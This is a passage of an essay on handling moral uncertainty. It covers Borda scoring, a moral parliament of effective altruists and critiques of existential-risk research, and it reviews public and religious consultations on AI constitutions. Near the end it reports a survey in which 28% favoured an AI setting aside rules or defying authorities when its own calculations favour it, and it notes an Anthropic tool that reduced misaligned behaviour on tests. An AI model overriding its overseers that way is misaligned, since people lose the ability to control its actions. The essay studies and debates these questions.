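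If the donor also considers closing the existing clinics, the worst option on both views, safety research gets 0.84 and new clinics 0.51. The ranking flips because the added option widens the scale of the view that counts only present people, so that view's preference for new clinics counts for less. The donor could avoid this by rescaling over all possible options, but Greaves and Ord note that this wider set is difficult to define. MacAskill and his co-authors accept that, when someone faces three options in separate choices, their account can lead her to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

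For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and his co-authors defend the Borda Rule. In the version that Rethink Priorities uses, an option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The person then weights each score by their credence in that theory. Population size no longer matters, and even a strict Kantian can take part, because she only has to rank the options.

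The drawback is that a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. MacAskill and his co-authors also name two objections, that the result depends on how a person divides up the options and that the method violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that an option chosen from a list should still be chosen when other options are removed.

The donor's case illustrates both objections. With two options, the Borda scores are −0.2 for safety research and 0.2 for new clinics. If someone splits safety research into a strong project and a slightly weaker one, and both views rank the strong project higher, the scores change. The strong project gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.8, and new clinics get 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 2, or 0.4. Safety research now wins, but it would lose again without the weaker project. Whoever lists the projects can influence the outcome without changing any moral view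 or weight.

### One community, six methods

To test how much the choice of rule matters, Rethink Priorities filled a parliament based on the 2019 survey of effective altruists. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians. The largest shares went to two theories that value present and future people equally. Many of the remaining seats went to egalitarianism, to represent effective altruists who mainly care about how people treat animals. Rethink Priorities then had the parliament divide money among nine imaginary projects, three each on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

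| Method | How it decides | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | follows the view with the highest credence | catastrophic-risk projects |
| Expected choiceworthiness | picks the split of money with the highest average score, weighted by credence | AI and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked choice | eliminates the project with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes until one project has a majority | shrimp welfare |
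| Approval voting | picks the split that the most delegates find good enough | a broad spread, but little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | lets each view spend a share of the budget equal to its credence | a very wide spread |
| Nash bargaining | starts from the marketplace and allows deals that leave every party better off | nearly the same spread |

Critics claim that the weights let the community's own view prevail. This is true of favourite theory, which ignores every view except the most popular one. The claim is much weaker for the marketplace, where negative utilitarians make up a sixth of the parliament and control a sixth of the money. Expected choiceworthiness puts money into AI and shrimp because the stakes for each are large on some views. Enormous numbers of shrimp can raise the stakes as much as enormous numbers of future people, if shrimp count for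 enough.

Favourite theory is also easy to manipulate. MacAskill and his co-authors describe a woman with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, who therefore follows utilitarianism. She then learns that her utilitarianism is two slightly different theories and gives each 30%. Under the rule, she must now follow the non-consequentialist theory, although she has found no new reason to believe it.

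Voting methods also have flaws. Rethink Priorities' guide describes a case in which approval voting chooses an option that half the delegates find merely acceptable over one that 45% think is by far the best. Ranked-choice voting immediately eliminates an option that everybody ranks second, because nobody ranks it first.

The parliament's results are only an illustration, because the designers had to guess how a single survey answer translates into seats. In another run, they gave every view equal representation and made the Cassandra Fund, the imaginary publicity campaign, ten times larger. The fund then became the favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Bargaining therefore offers less protection against large stakes than the main run suggests.

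Rethink Priorities concludes that the choice of method matters a great deal, and that people who are unsure about morality are also unsure which method to use. MacAskill and his co-authors could find only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the subject at length before theirs. Some effective altruists go further and conclude that nobody should be confident that any one cause is best. They point out that the arguments for each method rest largely on intuitions about imaginary cases, and that every method has some unwelcome implication its defenders must accept. Effective altruists distrust a single randomised trial until someone repeats it, and a philosophical argument for a method is weaker evidence than a trial.

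This argument still allows some firm comparisons. If two charities do the same work and one does it more cheaply, the cheaper one is better on every method. The argument is also a reason for caution about claims that preventing extinction deserves nearly all of a donor's money. But it does not show that she should divide her money among causes, though many people infer this from it. The marketplace and approval voting recommend dividing it, while favourite theory and ranked choice do not, so a donor who divides her money because she cannot choose a method has in effect chosen one that recommends doing so.

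### Whose credences

MacAskill and his co-authors leave open whether the weights should be the decision-maker's actual credences or those she ought to have given her evidence. A critic may propose basing the weights on the views of philosophers or the public instead. The table below uses invented figures to show when this would matter to the choice of whether to make Greaves and Ord's 0.1% sacrifice. All the remaining credence goes to a person-affecting view.

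| Source of the weights | Total utilitarianism | Averaging, at 99 to 1 | Variance voting, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 60% | sacrifice | sacrifice |
| Philosophers | 20% | sacrifice | no sacrifice |
| The public | 2% | sacrifice | no sacrifice |

Under averaging, the three groups reach the same decision, so there would be little point in criticizing the community's weights. The public's decision would change only if its figure fell below 1%. When the rule limits the effect of stakes, the decision depends on which group's weights are used. Critics of the weights therefore have to say which rule they have in mind.

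None of the three sets of weights follows from counting how many people favour each theory, because the theory people say they favour is a poor guide to their credences. Suppose everyone in a country gives total utilitarianism a credence of 20% and some other theory 80%. A survey of favourites would give total utilitarianism no weight, so averaging would ignore it. A survey of credences would give it a weight of 20%, enough to dominate the decision about the sacrifice.

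Even an accurate survey of credences would have to be interpreted differently for each group. Agreement among effective altruists adds little evidence, because people with similar views tend to join and members read much of the same work. Disagreement among philosophers is a good reason not to put nearly all of one's credence in a single theory. But if 30% of philosophers favour a theory, the theory does not necessarily have a 30% chance of being true. Philosophers may share a mistake, or a minority of them may have the better argument. Most members of the public have never considered how to rank populations of different sizes, so their answers are weak evidence about that question.

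The public should be included for a different reason. Its members will live with the result, which gives them a claim to a say in the decision whether or not their beliefs are likely to be true. Greaves and Ord suggest that their method could also apply to a group whose members disagree, but its results then look much less acceptable. If 2% of citizens are certain of total utilitarianism and the rest reject it, averaging would let the 2% impose the sacrifice on everyone because they believe more is at stake, whereas an ordinary election would give them no extra votes for that belief.

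Rethink Priorities' guide says bargaining is a more literal model for groups than for a single person, because group members often do control their own money. Under the marketplace, the 2% would spend 2% of the budget on the projects they think most important and could trade with the others. That works for grants, but a country cannot enforce 2% of a halt to AI training, so its citizens would still need a way to decide together.

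## Whether the public should help choose the list

Cremer and Kemp claim that the founders of existential risk research built the field on a moral outlook that few other people share. They therefore think assemblies of ordinary citizens should deliberate on any policy meant to reduce existential risk, and that a wider public should have to approve it. They also want researchers in the field to have more varied values and beliefs.

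### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations people ought to do what has the best expected effect on the far future. Someone who holds all three views will think that a technologically advanced future could be enormously valuable, that losing it would be an existential catastrophe, and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to prevent that loss. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that real writers match to different degrees.

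Cremer and Kemp use citation counts to show the influence of Bostrom's approach to global catastrophes. By May 2021, his papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed another approach had 24. Bostrom's papers had been out longer, but that explains only part of such a large gap.

The evidence that few people share the outlook is weaker. In the survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, and only a fraction of those can be total utilitarians. In the later PhilPapers survey, the share of consequentialists was closer to three in ten. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, with a median age of 30 to 33. That survey doesn't show how many people outside the association would agree with its members, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody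 knows. On future people, they cite studies in which lay people's answers change with the wording, as they did when Schubert and his colleagues asked about extinction. They conclude cautiously that the combined vision is "likely a rare view among the global population".

Counting only people who hold all three beliefs also makes the outlook look rarer. If one person in five held each belief and the beliefs were unrelated, fewer than one in a hundred would hold all three. The same would be true of almost any three contested opinions about God, politics and animals. The techno-utopian beliefs reinforce one another, so the real overlap is probably larger. It would still be more useful to know how many people accept each belief separately, because a robustness test can include one without the others, such as total utilitarianism without transhumanism.

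Cremer and Kemp concede that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They object to relying on one unusual outlook alone when people are unsure about morality, politics and the facts. This is a reason to lengthen the list, but not to remove total utilitarianism from it. They also say that experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions, so experts who have such arguments could still dismiss them.

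### Money and universities

Rarity matters more when the people concerned have power. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite from the political theorist Hélène Landemore: a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the wider population would be unlikely to produce. They think the field fits this definition. Most of it is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels.

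Wealthy donors fund much of the field's work. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin backed its $25 million programme on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, though some of that went to work on non-existential risks. Some of these donors also hold advisory positions.

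Cremer and Kemp argue that it matters how unusual the field's scholars are, because the field has deliberately sought influence beyond academic papers. A report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has brought prominent scholars' advice to the British government.

A donor's wealth can affect which questions people are willing to ask, though it is no evidence that the research is mistaken. When Cremer and Kemp published their paper, Cremer described losing friends, collaborators and mentors in the arguments that preceded it. One dispute was over whether funders linked to effective altruism would stop supporting the two of them and their institutions. Her account is evidence that people feared losing this funding, but not that any funder withdrew it. That fear could still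 keep a view off the list, because a junior researcher who notices the view is missing may decide to say nothing.

Some effective altruists welcomed the proposal to concentrate on outcomes that are bad under most moral theories, but replied that most of the field's work already does this, because AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are plausible priorities under many worldviews. This reply is largely right about preventing extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that different theories give people reason to care about extinction, but deny that those theories also support strong longtermism. The reply therefore supports choosing AI as a subject, but doesn't settle how much people should give up for safety or which futures they should try to reach.

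### Two reasons to ask outsiders

People may want to consult the public for either of two reasons. The first is that outsiders may notice a moral consideration missing from the list. The second is legitimacy, the idea that people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether to take it, whatever the truth about ethics.

Either of the two reasons can apply without the other. If a philosopher wrote a complete and correct list of moral considerations, nobody would need to consult the public to improve it, but a company that used the list to make decisions that put people's lives at risk would still owe those people a say. The reverse is true of Aquinas, whose writings can add something to the list although he bears none of the risk and has no claim to a vote.

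Cremer and Kemp argue both that the future of humanity is a communal project, which is mainly a point about legitimacy, and that democratic groups reason better than narrow ones, which is a point about knowledge. They add that voters act as a fail-safe by refusing extreme measures.

For the claim about reasoning, Cremer and Kemp cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group whose members are individually better. The members of a strong but uniform group all get stuck at the same point, while in a diverse group someone can usually find the next improvement. The result assumes that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. Engineers trying to make a bridge lighter meet that condition because they can weigh it, but people who disagree about whether extra happy lives have value do not. So the result gives Cremer and Kemp good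 support on forecasting, such as predicting how an AI system might fail, but much less on which moral view is correct.

Diversity helps with the list in a simpler way, by making it more likely that someone raises a consideration the community would often miss. Suppose one person in 50 in the general population would raise a certain consideration, such as a duty to ancestors, but only one in 1,000 within a particular community would. A random group of 150 people from the general population has a 95% chance of including someone who raises it, while a random group of 150 from the community has a 14% chance. Someone still has to write the point down and take it seriously.

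The two reasons also call for different participants. An organiser who wants knowledge should invite more people with unusual views than their numbers would justify, because the hundredth Lutheran will probably add less new information than the first Jain. If the aim is legitimacy, everyone should have an equal chance of selection or an equal vote, even if most of them repeat one another.

### When most people are wrong

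Large majorities have accepted slavery and denied women the vote, so a critic may doubt that the public should have any part in choosing moral views. A calculation that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows that a majority's reliability depends on each voter's chance of being right. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time, and consulting more people will make the error look more certain.

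This objection counts against voting on which view is correct. It has much less force against asking people for considerations, because one person with a good reason can add an entry to the list even if everyone else disagrees. In a slave-owning society, a list could have come to include the interests of slaves in this way. The knowledge reason therefore supports an open call for arguments more than it supports a poll.

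A poll could also shorten the list. No religion or moral theory has the support of most of the world's people, so a rule that kept only majority views would leave almost nothing. A more lenient rule would keep the views that people think deserve consideration, even if they don't hold those views themselves. Many Catholics, for example, would presumably agree that Buddhist ethics deserves consideration. But an assembly might still remove the interests of people a million years from now, or the suffering of farmed animals if only eight members in 100 thought it important.

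A lower threshold helps only partly. If any view with 5% support stayed on the list, the eight members would succeed. But Jains, whose ethic of non-violence extends to insects, make up fewer than one in 1,000 people worldwide, so even a 1% threshold would exclude their view. Without a threshold, a view that almost nobody finds credible could block a policy under the strict rule. Organisers could instead keep every entry for which someone can give a reason that others understand, and let people argue about how much weight it deserves. This also requires judgement, but the judges would have to explain their decisions.

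If the case for public involvement rests on legitimacy, it matters less that majorities can be wrong. A patient may refuse an operation that would have saved her, because the body at risk is hers. Voters have a similar claim over the risks they bear themselves, even if they choose badly. Their claim over what they do to others is much weaker. AI also affects animals and future generations, who cannot vote, and legitimacy does not give present voters the authority to declare that they don't matter.

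A society could appoint someone to speak for future people, as Wales did when it created a Future Generations Commissioner. That person can represent people who will live in 2100 whatever happens. Representing people who will exist only if a particular policy goes ahead is harder, because it requires taking sides between total utilitarianism and the person-affecting view.

Cremer and Kemp's fail-safe has a similar limit. They expect voters to reject catastrophic risks because voters would be among the dead, and they note that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Famine and war harm people who can vote, or whose relatives can, so these examples are reassuring about an AI massacre but much less so about harm to animals. The examples also involve elected governments with the power to act, and an assembly that advises researchers might not do as well.

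Other evidence they cite is more encouraging about the public's concern for nature. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of the natural world. Their members were ordinary people who, given time to discuss the subject, asked for protection beyond their own immediate interests. But these assemblies were convened specifically to discuss the climate, so their recommendations may not generalise far.

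Voters may also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp mention that many people lament the public's risk aversion over genetically modified crops and nuclear power. If Bostrom's calculation about lifespans is roughly right, too much caution about AI would lead to the deaths of patients who might otherwise have been cured. A fail-safe that stops dangerous projects will also stop some good ones, and the people who lose most from that are a minority in any electorate.

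### What the public has been asked

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on one another's statements and add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution, a written set of principles that a developer uses to shape a model's behaviour. AI for Humanity's *Sigmund Droid* describes it as one of the first collectively designed constitutions.

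About half of the ideas in the public's version matched those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The exercise therefore contributed a moral consideration, though a modest one that few people would dispute.

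The process was less suited to finding controversial statements, because the organisers kept those that won broad agreement and dropped those that divided people. That makes sense for a single set of rules that one chatbot has to follow, but the reason to list rival moral views is to include the ones that divide people.

#### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's larger programme, the Global Dialogues, surveys people around the world about AI every other month. Participants join online sessions on Remesh, a platform for group discussion, so they can explain their answers as well as choose them. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, but its *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, reports six dialogues and over 10,000 people. The sample sizes for seven rounds in Hadfield and Konya's *The Global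 Representativeness Index* (2026) add up to about 7,500.

Hadfield, who has a Collective Intelligence Project address, and Konya also measure how closely their participants resemble the world's population. Their score is 1 minus the share of the sample that would have to be replaced to match that population. If a survey had 70% men and the world had 50%, a fifth of the respondents would have to be replaced, and the score would be 0.8.

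| Characteristic | Average score over seven rounds |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Religion | 0.81 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion together | 0.50 |
| Country, gender and age together | 0.34 |

No sample of 1,000 could score more than about 0.79 on the last row, because the world has too many combinations of country, gender and age. The Global Dialogues score less than half of that. The organisers recruit participants online to achieve a suitable mix instead of drawing names at random, although the Collective Intelligence Project has told a reader that one round used a "stratified representative sample". The Dialogues still do better than some respected large probability surveys, which cover fewer countries and score below 0.22. Weighting the answers can correct some imbalances, but it makes the estimates less precise and cannot supply the opinions of groups that nobody reached.

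The score for religion is the most relevant here. About 80% of effective altruists were non-religious in 2022, compared with roughly a quarter of the world's people. If people are divided only into religious and non-religious, more than half of effective altruists would have to switch groups to match the world, which gives a score of about 0.45. Dividing the religious by faith could only lower it. By this measure, the Global Dialogues come much closer to the world's religious make-up than effective altruists do.

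Public consultations may not have found any missing moral view. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 28% of participants in 2025 thought an AI system should set aside rules or defy authorities when its own calculations favour doing so. That question resembles the dispute between consequentialists and people who believe in moral constraints, and over two thirds of participants did not take the consequentialist side. The result could help someone who wants to base weights on public opinion, but the organisers had already put both considerations into the question.

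Anyone who uses such figures as weights should check where they come from. The Collective Intelligence Project's review says that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives 38% for almost the same question, which would make this a minority view, and AI for Humanity gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots. The figures may come from different rounds, or someone may have confused two questions.

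The dialogues also suggest that a public list might extend beyond humans. AI for Humanity reports that 36.3% of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, and the Collective Intelligence Project found deep cultural divides on the subject. Some effective altruists are already interested in machine minds, so the public and the community may be closer on this point than critics expect. But people can feel that a chatbot is conscious without thinking that anyone owes it anything, and most participants did not believe that AI genuinely cares about them.

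In a related exercise in the United States, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what political bias in a chatbot would look like. The process produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. More than 70% agreed across political groups. The public helped to write the standard, though the organisers had chosen its subject.

One reader of the 2025 review, who was promoting a rival platform, complained that the organisers control the topics, who takes part and how sessions run. The organisers of any survey have this control, but it matters more when the purpose is to discover what they have overlooked. The Collective Intelligence Project's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which is also on Cremer and Kemp's list of well-funded bodies, and its partners include Anthropic and OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these funders and partners influenced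 the results, but a programme that depends on the field's donors is an imperfect check on the field's assumptions.

The United Nations runs a separate event with a similar name, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Governments spoke for their citizens there, which gives the event a kind of legitimacy that an online sample lacks, although some of those governments do not face free elections. A recurring theme was the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. The delegates were therefore stressing fairness between countries, which the usual comparison of total utilitarian, person-affecting and suffering-focused views omits. But philosophers have long argued about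 global justice, so there were already people who could have pointed out the omission.

#### Religious leaders

AI companies have also begun to consult the people least represented in the AI safety community. In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to a private two-day summit at its headquarters, according to *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* (Bryan, 2026). The guests were Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business. They discussed how Claude, the company's chatbot, should respond to people who are grieving or at risk. They also discussed whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. Two of the guests, the priest Brendan McGuire and the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, said they were convinced the company's interest was genuine.

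The summit was part of a wider series. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these talks might inform Claude's constitution, a 29,000-word document. According to Business Report (2026), Anthropic's in-house philosopher Amanda Askell wrote it with other employees, and outside experts advised them.

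Anthropic says it does not want to align its models with any one tradition. It is mainly interested in how good character forms, a subject on which religious communities have long experience. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation repeatedly brought up mentors, who can act as an external conscience when someone feels pressure to betray her own values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several of the company's internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause.

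The tool is a good example of outsiders contributing knowledge, but it left the list unchanged because it reminds the model of commitments its developers had already chosen. The question about a child of God comes closer to a new consideration, because it concerns the standing of machines in terms that a comparison of consequentialist views cannot accommodate. Anthropic has not said that it changed the constitution in response.

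An expert quoted in Scientific American says the company is "looking for what works" and may try religiously informed ideas to see whether they improve a model's behaviour. This is a sensible way to choose techniques, but it would be circular as a way to choose moral views, because someone must first decide which behaviour counts as an improvement.

Differences among faiths have also complicated efforts to draw up a common list. After a roundtable with faith leaders on principles for AI, Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "religious communities see priorities differently". If organisers keep only what every faith can endorse, they will probably end up with principles such as honesty and care for the vulnerable, which most secular views already include. They would drop distinctive claims first, such as the claim that human beings bear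 the image of God.

A company can learn from fifteen invited scholars, and it would make little sense to choose them by lot. Their participation doesn't provide legitimacy, though, because no congregation elected them to speak about AI and the company is free to ignore them. The table compares the exercises by the knowledge and legitimacy they provide.

| Exercise | What participants added | Their power over the decision |
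|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | a principle on disability rights | none; Anthropic chose what to adopt |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | mostly opinions on set questions | none; companies and governments may use the findings |
| American exercise on political bias | 107 criteria for judging chatbots | none; developers may adopt them |
| UN dialogue, 2026 | emphasis on gaps between countries | governments can act on it, but need not |
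| Anthropic's talks, 2026 | a reminder tool and a question about machines' standing | none; Anthropic decides |

Except for the UN dialogue, these exercises were mainly about how a chatbot should behave or what people think of chatbots. None asked participants to decide whether companies should build superintelligence at all. Moore, Kim and Benanti raised that question by signing the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, where no company had set the agenda. If a company only asks such people how its chatbot should comfort the grieving, it may learn a good deal but never hear their objection to what it is building.
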